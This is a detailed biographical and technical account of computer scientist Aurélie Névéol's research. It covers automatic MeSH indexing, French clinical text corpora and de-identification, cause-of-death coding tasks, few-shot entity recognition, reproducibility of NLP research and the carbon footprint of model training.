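# Aurélie Névéol: from medical indexing to research on language technology, ethics and bias

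## Career and research on automatic medical indexing

Aurélie Névéol is a French computer scientist who works on natural language processing (NLP), which uses software to analyse or produce human language. She is a researcher for the CNRS, France's national research organisation, at LISN, a computer science laboratory on the Université Paris-Saclay campus. In *Interroger l'IA et ses effets*, her frequent co-author Karën Fort (2026) gives her grade as "DR CNRS", for *directrice de recherche*, the senior grade of CNRS researcher. Névéol began with software that assigns subject headings to medical documents. She then built collections of French clinical text, and later took up research ethics and the measurement of social bias in language models. She did nearly all of this work with co-authors.

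The years of her degrees come from her entry in dblp, a public bibliography of computer science. The entry gives no start dates for her employers, so this section uses the addresses and titles on her papers instead.

- 2005: doctorate at INSA Rouen, an engineering school in Normandy, with a thesis on automating the cataloguing work of an online health catalogue.
- 2006 to at least 2008: the US National Library of Medicine (NLM) in Bethesda, Maryland. Névéol, Zeng and Bodenreider (2006), in *Besides Precision & Recall*, gave both an NLM address and a Rouen one for her. Two years later she was in NLM's postdoctoral programme, according to the acknowledgements of Névéol and Claveau (2008), in *Apprentissage artificiel de règles d’indexation pour MEDLINE*. Her papers with Zhiyong Lu, who led a group at NLM, run until 2013.
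- By 2014: LIMSI, the CNRS laboratory in Orsay that is now LISN.
- 2018: habilitation, the French qualification for supervising doctoral students, at Université Paris-Sud, on the processing of biomedical language.

LISN's *SEMantics and Information Extraction (SEME)* page lists her 2026 papers under the laboratory's department of language sciences and technologies.

### Headings, catalogues and the backlog

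A subject index lets readers find documents on a topic regardless of the words the authors used. In medicine, the standard vocabulary for this is MeSH (Medical Subject Headings), which NLM maintains. In 2008 it had about 24,000 headings in a hierarchy, where *thumb* is below *hand*, and 83 subheadings such as *surgery* or *diagnosis*. An indexer can attach a subheading to a heading to narrow it. For example, *diabetes/diagnosis* describes a document on detecting diabetes, so a reader who wants treatment advice can skip it. MeSH allows only certain combinations, so an indexer can use *hand/surgery* but not *hand/metabolism*.

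Two collections matter for Névéol's early work. CISMeF is a catalogue of French-language online health resources that Rouen University Hospital has run since 1995. MEDLINE is NLM's database of biomedical articles. In 2008 it held more than 17 million articles, with about fifteen headings each, and received 3 million queries a day.

CISMeF and MEDLINE both received documents faster than their indexers could handle them. CISMeF's five indexers added 50 resources a week to a catalogue of 14,000. They had indexed 3,000 teaching materials and had another 1,500 waiting, from which Névéol, Rogozan and Darmoni (2006), in *Automatic indexing of online health resources for a French quality controlled gateway*, extrapolated a total backlog of about 6,500. MEDLINE had to take in some 3,000 new publications a day. NLM had started a project on automatic indexing in 1996, faced with what Mork, Aronson and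 Demner-Fushman (2017), in *12 years on*, call "a growing workload and dwindling resources". The project produced the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), which had been suggesting headings to NLM's indexers since 2002.

Manual indexing is slow because it takes judgement. An indexer decides which topics are central and how many headings a document needs, from very few for a hospital's website to several dozen for a clinical guideline. Some headings never appear in the text. For example, a report on similar studies in France, Germany and Sweden should get the heading *comparative study*, even if it never uses that phrase.

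When CISMeF's indexers tried an earlier French program, NOMINDEX, in 2001, they estimated that correcting its output took much longer than indexing from scratch. Névéol and her co-authors therefore made a low rate of wrong suggestions a main aim of their own system.

Researchers usually score such a system against the headings a human chose for the same document. Suppose the human assigned 10 headings, the software proposes 8, and 5 of those are among the human's 10. Precision, the share of proposals that are right, is 5/8, or 62.5%. Recall, the share of right answers that the software found, is 5/10, or 50%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

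$$F1 = \frac{2 \times 0.625 \times 0.5}{0.625 + 0.5} = 55.6\%$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and stays close to the lower of the two, so a system cannot get a high F1 by proposing only one likely heading or by proposing every heading.

### How the Rouen indexer worked

The system compared a document in a single pass, whatever the dictionary's size, with a dictionary of MeSH terms, their synonyms and their inflected forms, so that *personnes âgées* (elderly people) produced the heading *aged*. It also used small hand-written grammars for phrases that imply a heading paired with a subheading. For example, "vaccin contre" (vaccine against) followed by a disease produced the heading for that disease with the subheading *prevention & control*. Névéol wrote these grammars after interviewing CISMeF's chief indexer about when to use a given subheading. The work took about one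 working day per subheading.

Where no grammar applied, the program paired a heading with a subheading from the same sentence if MeSH allowed the combination. Otherwise, it tried the most frequent heading in the document. For example, a sentence in a diabetes guideline might mention hospitalisation and mortality. MeSH does not allow *hospitalisation/mortality*, so the program would use *diabetes mellitus/mortality*, which is correct in this case.

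The system then scored each candidate, starting with its number of occurrences. It divided the count for a general heading equally among the more specific ones and dropped the general heading. With 10 mentions of diabetes, 15 of type 1 and 4 of type 2, type 1 ended with 15 + 5 = 20 and type 2 with 4 + 5 = 9. Some versions then weighted the counts to favour terms that are rare in the rest of the catalogue. "Check tags", the headings for things like age group that indexers must always consider, went to the top of the list if they occurred more than once.

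To decide how many candidates to keep, the program looked for the sharpest relative drop in the ranked scores $S_1, S_2, \dots$:

$$T = \arg\max_i \frac{S_i - S_{i+1}}{S_i + S_{i+1}}$$

For scores of 200, 170, 15 and 4, the three ratios are 0.08, 0.84 and 0.58, so the cut comes after the second candidate. About a hundred further rules refined the result, for example by replacing *heart/transplantation* with the single heading *heart transplantation*.

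### Scores against the human index

*Indexation automatique de ressources de santé à l’aide d’un vocabulaire contrôlé* (Névéol, 2004) reports a first test of the system on ten diabetes documents, with a dictionary of about 500 entries. Half of the system's first four proposals matched the human index when it processed the full text, and 58% matched when it processed only summaries and section titles. Such a small test, on one disease and with a dictionary built around it, could show little more than that the procedure was sound. Névéol warned against taking the scores as representative.

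The 2006 paper used 57 documents, about 740,000 words in all. Its best-known figure is a precision of 53% after four proposals, which Névéol and colleagues compared to that of HONselect, an existing system. That figure rests on an assumption. The authors believed that CISMeF's indexers often forgot check tags, so they counted every check tag the software proposed as correct. The same version of the system looks quite different without that allowance:

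| Proposals kept | Precision / recall, human index as it stood | Precision / recall, all proposed check tags counted as correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.6% / 8.0% | 63.2% / 12.6% |
| 4 | 27.6% / 20.5% | 53.1% / 28.5% |
| 10 | 17.0% / 28.0% | 27.9% / 34.5% |

The assumption had some support, because the chief indexer assessed the check tags and the team planned to use the software to add missing ones across the catalogue. But it still accounts for about half of the main precision figure. The system did poorly on heading/subheading pairs, the feature that set it apart from its rivals, and only 18% of the pairs in the final index were correct.

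Human indexers also disagree with one another. The authors cited a 1983 NLM study in which indexers were 76% consistent on check tags and only 33% consistent on pairs. Consistency, which is a different measure from precision, usually means the number of terms two indexers share divided by the number of distinct terms either of them used. By that definition, 33% corresponds to an F1 of about 50%. The Rouen system's F1 after four proposals was about 24% on the plain human index and 37% with the check-tag allowance. The comparison is rough because the collections differ, but human disagreement does not seem to explain the whole gap.

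In a companion paper, *Indexation automatique de ressources de santé à l’aide de paires de descripteurs*, Névéol, Rogozan and Darmoni (2005) added a method that ignored the document's text. It found the ten catalogued resources whose titles shared the most words with the new resource's title and chose headings by a vote among them. On 82 randomly chosen resources, this title method had better precision than the language-based one for the first proposal (51% against 36%) and slightly worse precision after four (30% against 32%). Combining the two methods raised precision after four proposals to 38% and recall after fifty to 53%, compared with recall of 40% and 35% for the separate methods.

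The gain makes sense because the two methods fail in different cases. Neighbour voting can supply the heading *comparative study* without any cue in the text, but it can only suggest headings already used in the catalogue, about 11,000 of MeSH's 23,000. The title method also found too few neighbours for 11% of the documents.

Also in 2005, Névéol worked with James Mork and Alan Aronson of NLM and Stéfan Darmoni of Rouen to test a French and an English indexer on the same documents in both languages, this time scoring only headings, not subheadings. Névéol, Mork and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluation of French and English MeSH indexing systems with a parallel corpus*, reported that the first heading proposed by MTI, the English system, was correct 78% of the time, with 21% recall. For MAIF, the French system, the first heading was correct 37% of the time, with 6% recall. Recall was low because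 a single heading cannot cover a document that needs several. Since both systems indexed the same documents, MTI's lead was not due to easier material. It could be due to differences between the languages or between the systems, as MTI had already been in daily use for three years.

### Subheadings and learned rules at NLM

MTI proposed headings without subheadings, so Névéol's experience with heading and subheading pairs was clearly useful in Bethesda. With Sonya Shooshan, Susanne Humphrey, Mork and Aronson, she compared several ways of attaching subheadings, including hand-written rules and statistical methods. The best combination reached 48% precision and 30% recall, and NLM added a version to MTI after its indexers had checked it.

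Hand-written rules were precise but scarce, and NLM had only one for *administration & dosage*. Névéol and Vincent Claveau, a CNRS researcher in Rennes, set out to learn rules from articles that people had already indexed. A typical rule adds the pair *carboxylic acid/pharmacology* if MTI has suggested both a heading from the anatomy branch and a carboxylic acid.

They used inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for logical rules covering many positive examples and few negative ones. To learn rules for the subheading *pharmacology*, the program used all the headings to which an indexer had attached it as positive examples, and those that could have taken it but did not as negative examples. The program picked a positive example at random and wrote the most specific rule that fitted it. It then searched more general versions of that rule for the one with the highest share of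 positive examples among all those covered. It kept that rule, set aside the examples it covered and started again.

Because there are 24,000 MeSH headings, early searches for rules ran for days or exhausted the computer's memory. Claveau and Névéol changed the search to use the MeSH hierarchy, treating a rule about *mutation* as a more general form of a rule about *frameshift mutation*. Learning the rules for one subheading then took 37 to 75 minutes on a desktop machine.

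They trained on 100,000 MEDLINE records and tested on another 100,000, applying the rules to headings that MTI had proposed. The baseline attached subheadings at random, in proportion to how often indexers had used them with each heading.

| Subheading | Hand-written rules (precision / recall / F1) | Learned rules | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administration & dosage | 54 / 1 / 1 | 38 / 29 / 33 | 26 / 9 / 13 |
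| Metabolism | 58 / 20 / 30 | 49 / 38 / 43 | 37 / 12 / 18 |
| Pharmacology | 67 / 3 / 5 | 47 / 28 / 35 | 28 / 12 / 17 |
| Physiology | no rules | 46 / 24 / 32 | 28 / 10 / 15 |

The learned rules had higher F1 scores in every comparison because they found far more pairs, though with somewhat lower precision. MTI limited recall because it found only 45% of the headings the human indexers had chosen, and no rule can attach a subheading to a missing heading.

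Testing on four subheadings, three of which had few or no hand-written rules, favoured the learned rules. *Automatic inference of indexing rules for MEDLINE* (Névéol, Shooshan and Claveau, 2008) reported results for all 83 subheadings within MTI's complete attachment module, which already used other methods. There, the learned rules raised F1 from 32% to 34%, with recall up three points and precision down one. They still took little effort to produce and removed the need to interview an expert for each subheading.

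In 2011 Minlie Huang, Névéol and Lu returned to the headings themselves with a program that gathered candidate headings from articles similar to the new one and learned to rank them. A comparison in *MeSH Now*, a paper on a later indexing system, gives the program 39% precision, 71% recall and an F1 of 50% on an NLM test set. The 2011 version of MTI had 32% precision, 57% recall and an F1 of 41%. By 2014 MTI had overtaken the 2011 program with an F1 of 55%, and the MeSH Now system reached 61%.

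### What agreement with indexers can show

All these scores measure how closely software reproduces an existing human index. This is a reasonable goal for a tool used by people who follow a fixed policy, and it gives an easy, repeatable way to compare two programs. But scoring this way means treating the human's list as the complete and only right answer, and Névéol's own papers contain reasons to doubt that. For example, the indexers left out check tags. Exact matching also gives no credit for near misses. A program that proposes *diabetes/therapeutics* where the human wrote *diabetes/drug therapy* scores the same as one that proposes something absurd.

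Névéol, Zeng and Bodenreider tried two other ways of judging MTI on a random set of MEDLINE records. One measured how close in meaning MTI's terms were to the human indexer's, which allowed partial credit for near misses. The other tested retrieval, which is the purpose of an index. They used MTI's terms for an article as a query and compared the results with the articles that PubMed, NLM's search service, lists as related to the original. The retrieval test has a weakness, because an algorithm also selects PubMed's related articles. Agreement with them is evidence that MTI's terms lead to similar literature, but it does not show that a reader would find that literature useful.

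None of these scores measures whether indexers work faster. In Rouen, indexers called the system's output "rather helpful", but they reviewed it for only a few documents. *The road from manual to automatic semantic indexing of biomedical literature*, a history of the field, reports that NLM's MTI originally offered a long list of terms so that indexers could pick the ones they wanted, and that its precision was about 30% between 2007 and 2010. Around 2010, the indexers explained that the long list slowed them down, because they had to go back to the article when they saw an unexpected term to check whether MTI was wrong or they had missed something. The scores in *MeSH Now* are consistent with a change of approach after that, as MTI's precision rose from 32% to 57% between 2011 and 2014 while its recall fell from 57% to 53%. A gain in F1 that comes from recall, like that of the learned rules,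 may therefore help indexers less than it appears to.

NLM has since moved MEDLINE from manual to automatic indexing, and it introduced its current algorithm, MTIX, in 2024. When software assigns the terms, fewer people can catch a wrong heading before readers see it. *Sometimes the apple does fall far from the tree*, a 2025 study of records indexed under *Malus*, the apple genus, found that automatic indexing had wrongly assigned the heading because of names, acronyms, metaphors and idioms containing the word "apple". The study covered only one heading and did not look at headings that the software had missed.

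### Masked and autoregressive language models

Névéol's later work is largely about language models, which learn from large amounts of ordinary text and don't need a dictionary of headings.

A masked language model learns by filling in hidden words. Given "The patient took her ___ before breakfast", it uses the words on both sides to estimate how likely each word is to fill the gap. BERT, which Google released in 2018, and the French model CamemBERT both work this way. People mostly use such models to label or classify existing text.

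An autoregressive language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) using only the text before it. It would have to continue "The patient took her" without using the later mention of breakfast. It adds each predicted token to the text and predicts again, so it can write at length. The models behind ChatGPT are autoregressive.

The difference affects how researchers can test the two kinds of model. An autoregressive model gives the probability of a whole sentence directly, as the product of the probabilities it assigns to each token in turn. A masked model gives probabilities only for hidden words, so researchers compare two sentences by hiding their words one at a time and adding up the log probabilities.

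## Building and testing tools for French clinical text

At LIMSI, Névéol worked increasingly on hospital text, such as discharge summaries, procedure reports and letters between doctors. Much of the information hospitals have about their patients exists only in this form. Pooling such text across countries matters most for rare diseases. For example, only about 900 cases of Phelan-McDermid syndrome were known worldwide when patients' families set up an international registry.

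Hospital text is harder to study than MEDLINE, mainly because it is confidential. French rules require researchers to get patients' consent or to work on records that no longer identify them. The language is also difficult because doctors use clipped phrasing and many abbreviations, such as *hb* for haemoglobin, *SC* for *surface corporelle* (body surface) and *HTA* for high blood pressure. Outside English, researchers also have few dictionaries and annotated examples to start from.

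Névéol did much of this work with Pierre Zweigenbaum, a LIMSI researcher who had earlier worked on a medical lexicon for French. They surveyed each year's research on clinical NLP for a medical informatics yearbook, helped design an annotation scheme for French records, and organised public competitions on French medical text. They also joined colleagues in Sweden, Britain and the United States to review the field beyond English. *Clinical Natural Language Processing in languages other than English* (Névéol, Dalianis and colleagues, 2018) reports 4,486 papers on NLP in PubMed, of which 435 named one of the non-English languages searched for. French came first with 111. The count is rough, as the authors acknowledged, partly because many papers do not give the language in the title or abstract.

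Other languages had fewer resources than English. The UMLS, NLM's combined collection of medical vocabularies, had 9.1 million English terms and 1.3 million Spanish ones. Every other language had less than 5% of the English total. Researchers could use large sets of English patient records under agreements, but the review found only small or lightly annotated equivalents in Finnish, Swedish and Japanese.

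One approach is to adapt English software. This worked fairly well for detecting negation ("no sign of infection") in languages with sentence structure similar to English. It worked badly when the English program mixed rules about language with rules about the task. A team that tried to convert an English de-identification program to French ended up redesigning it. Translating German records into English and running an English program on them had only modest success. Névéol and colleagues concluded that languages other than English needed their own corpora and terminologies, as well as shared tasks in which several teams test their systems on the same data.

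### The MERLOT corpus

MERLOT is a collection of 500 French clinical notes with the medical content marked by hand. *Annotation of specialized corpora using a comprehensive entity and relation scheme* (2014), by Louise Deléger, Anne-Laure Ligozat, Zweigenbaum, Névéol and others, presented a first version of the annotation scheme. Leonardo Campillos, Deléger, Cyril Grouin, Thierry Hamon, Ligozat and Névéol then built the full corpus.

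The researchers started with 138,000 notes on about 2,000 patients and limited the corpus to one department, which treated digestive and liver diseases and nutrition. They drew ten random samples of 500 notes and kept the one whose mix of medical concepts was closest to that of the whole collection.

The team then de-identified the notes, removing or replacing details that could identify a patient. They ran a rule-based program on 100 notes and corrected its output by hand. They trained a statistical model on those notes, applied it to the 500 chosen for MERLOT, and had two people check each note, one after the other. Finally, they replaced the names, dates and addresses with plausible substitutes so that the notes still read like medical records.

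The scheme has 21 entity types, 11 attributes and 37 relation types. One entity can contain another. For example, the whole phrase *envahissement ganglionnaire* (spread to the lymph nodes) is a disorder, and *ganglionnaire* is also an anatomical term. Relations link a drug to its dose or a treatment to a disease. They also mark negation, so that a program doesn't count a note that rules out cancer as a case of cancer.

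Six annotators practised on the same ten notes and discussed their differences. Pairs of annotators then worked separately on another 95 notes and settled on a joint version. Three of the six annotated the remaining 395 alone. The finished corpus has 44,740 entities and 26,478 relations. After training, annotators needed about 27 minutes per note.

The team measured agreement as F1, treating one annotator's labels as the reference for the other's. On the notes that pairs had annotated, it averaged 79.3% for entities and 78.9% for relations, up from 68.1% on the first practice set. Agreement was lowest on the timing of events and on causation, which the team attributed partly to the annotators' lack of medical training. The figure for entities may be somewhat inflated because both annotators started from the same labels suggested by software. They had no suggested labels for relations, but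 they did start from an agreed set of entities.

The agreement with the hospital restricts the notes in MERLOT to the research partners. Other teams can reuse the guidelines and tools but cannot freely obtain the corpus, so MERLOT did not remove the obstacle that the 2018 review described.

### Testing de-identification

Researchers usually score de-identification software by the share of identifying details it finds, but a hospital deciding whether to release records needs to know whether a reader could still identify the patients. Grouin, Griffon and Névéol (2015), in *Is it possible to recover personal health information...?*, tested this with 60 documents, many chosen because the software was likely to make mistakes on them. Nobody corrected the software's output. About 10% of the identifying details in the final documents were original, and the rest were substitutes.

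Six people tried to pick out the original details and identify the patients. Two had developed the software, one was a clinician at the hospital that supplied the records, and three were outside researchers who knew neither the documents nor the method. The developers found up to half of the original details. The outside researchers found 15%, 2% and none, because the original details were hard to tell from the fake ones around them.

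Nobody identified a patient from the documents and public sources alone. The clinician identified two patients, with access to the hospital's information system and several documents about each. Grouin and colleagues therefore recommended that a corpus for a shared task contain documents from unrelated patients, use substitute place names from the same region as the originals, and be checked manually before release.

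The result is reassuring about outsiders, but the test used only 15 documents for each combination of conditions. It also did not include relatives or acquaintances, who might recognise a patient from the family situation and medical history in a single note.

### Coding causes of death

Névéol and Zweigenbaum used death certificates to run shared tasks on real French medical text. Statistical offices already assign codes to every certificate, so many reference answers were available. The codes come from ICD-10, the tenth revision of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases, which covers about 14,000 diseases and related concepts.

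The tasks were part of CLEF eHealth, a yearly European evaluation campaign. In 2016 five teams coded French certificates, and the best system reached an F1 of 84.8% on 27,850 of them. *CLEF eHealth 2017 Multilingual Information Extraction task Overview* (Névéol, Robert and colleagues, 2017) describes the next year's task, which was in English and French. The best French result was 86.7%, from a LIMSI system by Zweigenbaum and Thomas Lavergne, who were also among the organisers.

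The second line of a sample certificate in Névéol, Robert and colleagues (2018), *CLEF eHealth 2018 Multilingual Information Extraction task overview*, is "peritonite stercorale sur perforation colique", meaning peritonitis caused by faeces leaking through a hole in the colon. The doctor left the accent off *péritonite*, so a program that looks up exact spellings could miss it. The program also had to recognise two conditions in the line, assigning K65.9 to *peritonite stercorale* and K63.1 to *perforation colique*.

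Fourteen teams took part in the 2018 task, which covered three languages. The baseline in the table gave each line the two codes most often paired with the same line in the training data.

| Language | Training certificates | Test certificates | Best F1 | Baseline F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, codes matched to lines | 125,384 | 11,931 | 83.8% | 45.1% |
| French, codes given per certificate | 125,384 | 11,931 | 70.9% | 25.3% |
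| Hungarian, codes given per certificate | 84,703 | 21,176 | 96.3% | 20.2% |
| Italian, codes given per certificate | 14,502 | 3,618 | 95.2% | 16.9% |

The two French rows contain the same certificates. Statistical offices store the doctor's text and the final codes in separate files, sometimes in a different order. For one version of the French data, the organisers worked out which line had led to which code, and scores were much higher on that version.

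IxaMed, a team from Spain, won in all three languages with a neural network that treated coding as translation from the doctor's words into codes. On the line-matched French data, a French team came within about five points of IxaMed by looking up terms in a dictionary and handling some typing errors and abbreviations.

The certificates were produced differently in each language, so the higher Hungarian and Italian scores do not show that those languages are easier. French doctors had typed their certificates directly, mistakes included. Contractors had copied the Hungarian ones from paper and may have tidied them up. To protect confidentiality, Italy's statistics office had assembled artificial certificates from lines of different real ones, keeping the age, sex and causes of death consistent. The office's dictionary already covered up to 90% of the terms.

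A high F1 also did not guarantee good death statistics, which depend on a single primary cause for each person. The best Italian system found 94.5% of all codes but identified the primary cause in only 70.5% of certificates. These systems looked more useful for assisting human coders than for replacing them, and Névéol and colleagues proposed using them as assistants. Later work on French certificates had much more data. The system in *Neural Translation and Automated Recognition of ICD-10 Medical Entities From Natural Language* used just under 3 million certificates.

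### Synthetic clinical text

The Italian certificates were a simple form of synthetic text, artificial documents that researchers can share in place of confidential ones. A language model can produce such text more flexibly. Nicolas Hiebel, Olivier Ferret, Karën Fort and Névéol (2023) further trained French language models on clinical cases and used them to generate new ones. They then trained programs on the new cases to find and label mentions of diseases, drugs, procedures and the like, a task called clinical entity recognition. Tests on real annotated cases suggested that the synthetic text was useful for training.

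Generated text can be useful but still unsafe to share, because a model trained on patient records may memorise passages and repeat them. Estignard and colleagues examined this risk in 2025. Searching the output for copied names would probably not be enough, as the 2015 experiment suggests, because the clinician identified patients by combining details that were harmless on their own. Generated cases can also reproduce gender bias.

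### Learning from a hundred sentences

Another way to cope with scarce data is to use methods that need less of it. By 2024 many researchers hoped that large autoregressive models could recognise clinical entities through prompting, which gives a model a written instruction and a few examples. The established alternative was fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on annotated text. *Few-shot clinical entity recognition in English, French and Spanish* (Naguib, Tannier and Névéol, 2024) compared 13 prompted autoregressive models with 16 fine-tuned masked models on 14 datasets, eight of them clinical.

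Both kinds of model had the same 100 annotated sentences, which take one to two hours to produce. Each prompt covered one type of entity and included five or ten annotated sentences. The model had to copy a new sentence and put marks around each mention of that type. The researchers varied nine features of the prompt, such as its language and whether it included a definition of the entity type. Trying every combination would have taken $2^9 = 512$ experiments per model and dataset, so they tested the features one after another and kept the changes that helped.

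They chose the prompts using only the 100 sentences. Many earlier studies had tuned their prompts on large annotated collections, which a hospital with little data would not have, so their results probably overstated how well prompting works.

The table gives the best F1 of each kind on the clinical datasets. The last column is for a masked model trained on all the available annotations.

| Dataset | Best prompted model | Best fine-tuned masked model | Masked model, all data |
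|---|---|---|---|
| English clinical cases | 48.8% | 63.7% | 71.8% |
| English discharge summaries | 30.9% | 48.0% | 71.2% |
| English research abstracts | 40.0% | 55.2% | 81.5% |
| French clinical cases | 65.2% | 77.9% | 82.8% |
| French drug leaflets | 44.3% | 66.1% | 74.8% |
| French article titles | 43.3% | 56.4% | 71.3% |
| Spanish clinical cases | 22.6% | 35.8% | 41.1% |
| Spanish hospital referrals | 43.7% | 57.8% | 73.6% |

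The masked models led by 13 to 22 points on every clinical dataset and used much less energy. The gap could be much smaller on general text, such as Spanish Wikipedia, where the best scores were 80.5% for prompting and 81.2% for fine-tuning. Even the masked models scored well below what they achieved with full training data, so Naguib and colleagues suggested using the models to propose labels for human annotators to correct, as the MERLOT team had done with older software.

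The authors ran each experiment only once, but a lead this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance. A bigger limitation is that the French datasets came from published cases, leaflets and article titles, not hospital records, so the French results may not hold for hospital notes.

The prompted models are also now old. The strongest were versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral that a laboratory could run on its own computers without sending patient data to a company. Newer models do much better on related tasks. *Token and Span Classification for Entity Recognition in French Historical Encyclopedias* (2025) tested OpenAI models by prompting them with a few examples. On one difficult category of names for people, recall rose from 2.5% with GPT-4o to 57.8% with the newer o4-mini. Prompting beat a fine-tuned program on some categories but remained weak on rare and ambiguous ones.

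Fine-tuning also works on autoregressive models, but the 2024 comparison did not test this. In 2026, *Impact of fine-tuning generative models for natural language inference for clinical trials* reported that fine-tuned models did better than prompted ones at judging whether statements follow from clinical trial documents or whether patients match a trial. The difference was sometimes small, especially when the researchers chose the examples in the prompt carefully. Neither study repeats the 2024 experiment on clinical entities, so the size of the masked models' lead in 2024 does not reliably indicate how current models would compare.

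Masked models remain competitive where annotations are plentiful. *CardioLM* (2026) covers heart medicine in seven European languages, with more than 400,000 annotations checked by clinicians. XLM-RoBERTa-large, a general multilingual masked model fine-tuned on all seven languages at once, gave the best results for nearly every language and type of entity. Extra training on cardiology text was not decisive. Naguib and colleagues had likewise found little benefit from medical versions of masked models, except in Spanish. For French, *A Benchmark Evaluation of Clinical Named Entity Recognition in French* (Bannour, Servan and colleagues, 2024) found that the biomedical model CamemBERT-bio consistently beat DrBERT, another biomedical model, while the general model FlauBERT was competitive. A general masked model is therefore a reasonable place to start for a hospital with enough annotated text.

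## Audits of how language research is done

Névéol ran shared tasks on medical text, which let her test whether other people could repeat a published result. She later worked on studies of language research's energy use and its ties to large technology companies.

### Repeating published results

A shared task should make results easy to repeat, because every team has the same data and the same scoring program. At CLEF eHealth 2016, the organisers gave teams an extra week to submit their software as well as their results. Three of the seven teams did so, all for the task of coding causes of death. Four analysts then tried to install and run the programs on their own computers, following the teams' instructions and spending at most one working day on each.

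The analysts reported their results in *Replicability of Research in Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (Névéol, Grouin and colleagues, 2016). They reproduced the submitted scores exactly for two of the three programs, although not every attempt worked. For the third program, one analyst's computer ran out of memory, another analyst could not run it at all, and the only one who got a result had an F1 that differed from the submitted one by two points.

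Most of the difficulty came from missing practical details. One analyst ran a program without trouble because their computer already had the right version of Java. Another had an older version, got error messages, and had to search the program's code to find the version it needed. Névéol and colleagues also checked 11 of their own machine learning papers and found they had given software version numbers only 9% of the time.

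The pilot probably made repeating results look easier than it usually is. The teams had volunteered, and nobody submitted a usable program for the harder task of finding and labelling medical terms in text.

"Reproducible" can also mean several things. In 2018 Kevin Bretonnel Cohen, one of the four analysts, published a paper with Névéol and eight others that separated three dimensions of reproducibility. Clément Morand, Névéol and Anne-Laure Ligozat summarised them in *Journée Éthique et TAL 2024* (Fort and Névéol, 2024), the proceedings of a study day on ethics and NLP:

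- Value: the repeated experiment gives exactly the same number. This is rare because many programs involve some randomness.
- Finding: the repeated experiment gives a result close to the original one.
- Conclusion: the repeated experiment leads to the same interpretation, even if the numbers differ.

In an invented example, a paper reports an F1 of 80% for program A and 75% for program B, and concludes that A is better. A second team that gets 79% and 74% has reproduced the finding and the conclusion but not the values. If it gets 65% and 60%, it has reproduced only the conclusion.

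A 2019 survey asked NLP researchers about their experience of reproducing results. Margot Mieskes wrote it up with Karën Fort, Névéol, Grouin and Cohen, in the first joint paper by Névéol and Fort that dblp lists. *A Systematic Review* (2021), which covers research on reproducibility, reports that in the survey, 24.9% of attempts to reproduce one's own results and 56.7% of attempts to reproduce another team's failed to reach the same conclusions. These rates are high, since agreement on the conclusion is the easiest of the three levels to reach. But they rely on respondents' memories, and people who had struggled to repeat an experiment may have been more likely to answer. A failed attempt can also be the fault of the person repeating the work.

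Hospitals process text with long chains of programs, and a change in any one can alter the result. In *Can reproducibility be improved in clinical natural language processing?* (2021), Digan, Névéol and colleagues compared seven clinical NLP suites against a list of good practices, partly drawn from bioinformatics. Their recommendations included recording the computer's memory and operating system, recording each tool's settings, and avoiding manual steps. All seven suites had 15 of the features on the list. Suites built on a workflow manager, which runs the steps of an analysis in a set order, followed more of the recommendations. The comparison shows which suites make it easier to repeat an analysis, but following a checklist does not guarantee that a second hospital would get the same results.

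### Estimating a carbon footprint

Névéol's work on environmental cost is mostly with Ligozat, a colleague at LISN. To estimate the footprint of a training run, researchers multiply the energy it used by the carbon intensity of the electricity, meaning the emissions per kilowatt-hour. They then add a share of the emissions from making the hardware:

$$\text{footprint} = \text{energy} \times \text{carbon intensity} + \text{hardware share}$$

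Suppose, with invented figures, that a server with eight graphics cards trains a model for 100 hours, and each card draws 400 watts. The cards use 8 × 0.4 × 100 = 320 kWh, or 384 kWh if cooling and other overheads add 20%. Suppose also that making the server emitted 3,000 kg of CO₂ equivalent, a unit that combines greenhouse gases by their warming effect. If the server lasts three years and is busy half the time, it works for 13,140 hours, so this run's share of the manufacturing emissions is 3,000 × 100 / 13,140, or about 23 kg.

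| Source of emissions | Clean electricity (0.05 kg per kWh) | Carbon-intensive electricity (0.5 kg per kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 19 kg | 192 kg |
| Hardware share | 23 kg | 23 kg |
| Total | 42 kg | 215 kg |

Switching to clean electricity cuts the total by 80% in this example, but the amount from hardware stays the same and makes up more than half of what is left.

Several free tools do the electricity part of this calculation. Some, such as CodeCarbon, measure consumption while a program runs, while others, such as Green Algorithms, estimate it from the hardware type and running time. In 2021 Nesrine Bannour, Sahar Ghannay, Névéol and Ligozat compared the existing tools and used them to estimate the footprint of entity recognition in French. Their figures covered the use of the equipment but not its manufacture. Citing their comparison, Fort says that a well-known set of 2019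 estimates for language models counted only one of four sources of emissions.

Morand, Névéol and Ligozat later tried to reproduce the carbon figures in five NLP studies, including the one from 2021. They used their own tool, MLCA, which also counts hardware manufacture. For three studies, they had to ask the authors for equipment details missing from the papers. They came close to the published figures for three studies, but for the other two they could reproduce only the general conclusion that longer experiments have a larger footprint.

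One of those two was the 2021 comparison by Névéol and her colleagues. A tool called Carbon Tracker had automatically picked the wrong carbon intensity for France, and the value varied between results though it should have been constant. In the other study, the published figures were several orders of magnitude too high. Its authors ran new experiments after hearing about the problem, and Morand, Névéol and Ligozat could reproduce the new results.

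### Rising footprints and the rebound effect

In *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025) applied this kind of calculation to 234 AI models released over about a decade, more than half of them for language or speech. They took the models from a database of 897 notable systems kept by the research group Epoch AI. For 131 models, they multiplied the number of cards by the reported training time. For the other 103, they divided the number of calculations in the training run by about 27% of the card's top speed, which is the speed they assumed cards reach in practice.

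They estimated that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 57 million card-hours and 32.8 GWh of electricity. The estimated footprint was about 15,000 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent, including 3,300 tonnes from manufacturing the hardware. Manufacturing also accounted for nearly all of the run's use of scarce metals.

Across the 234 models, energy use, carbon footprint and metal use all grew exponentially between 2013 and 2025. Release date explained only about a third of the variation in each, because developers still train many small models. The growth occurred even though graphics cards were doing far more calculations per watt, and models trained on more efficient cards tended to use more energy in total.

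Morand and colleagues also simulated a scenario in which the carbon intensity of electricity fell by 25% a year from 2019, a total cut of about 82% by 2025. The footprints of new models still rose in that scenario.

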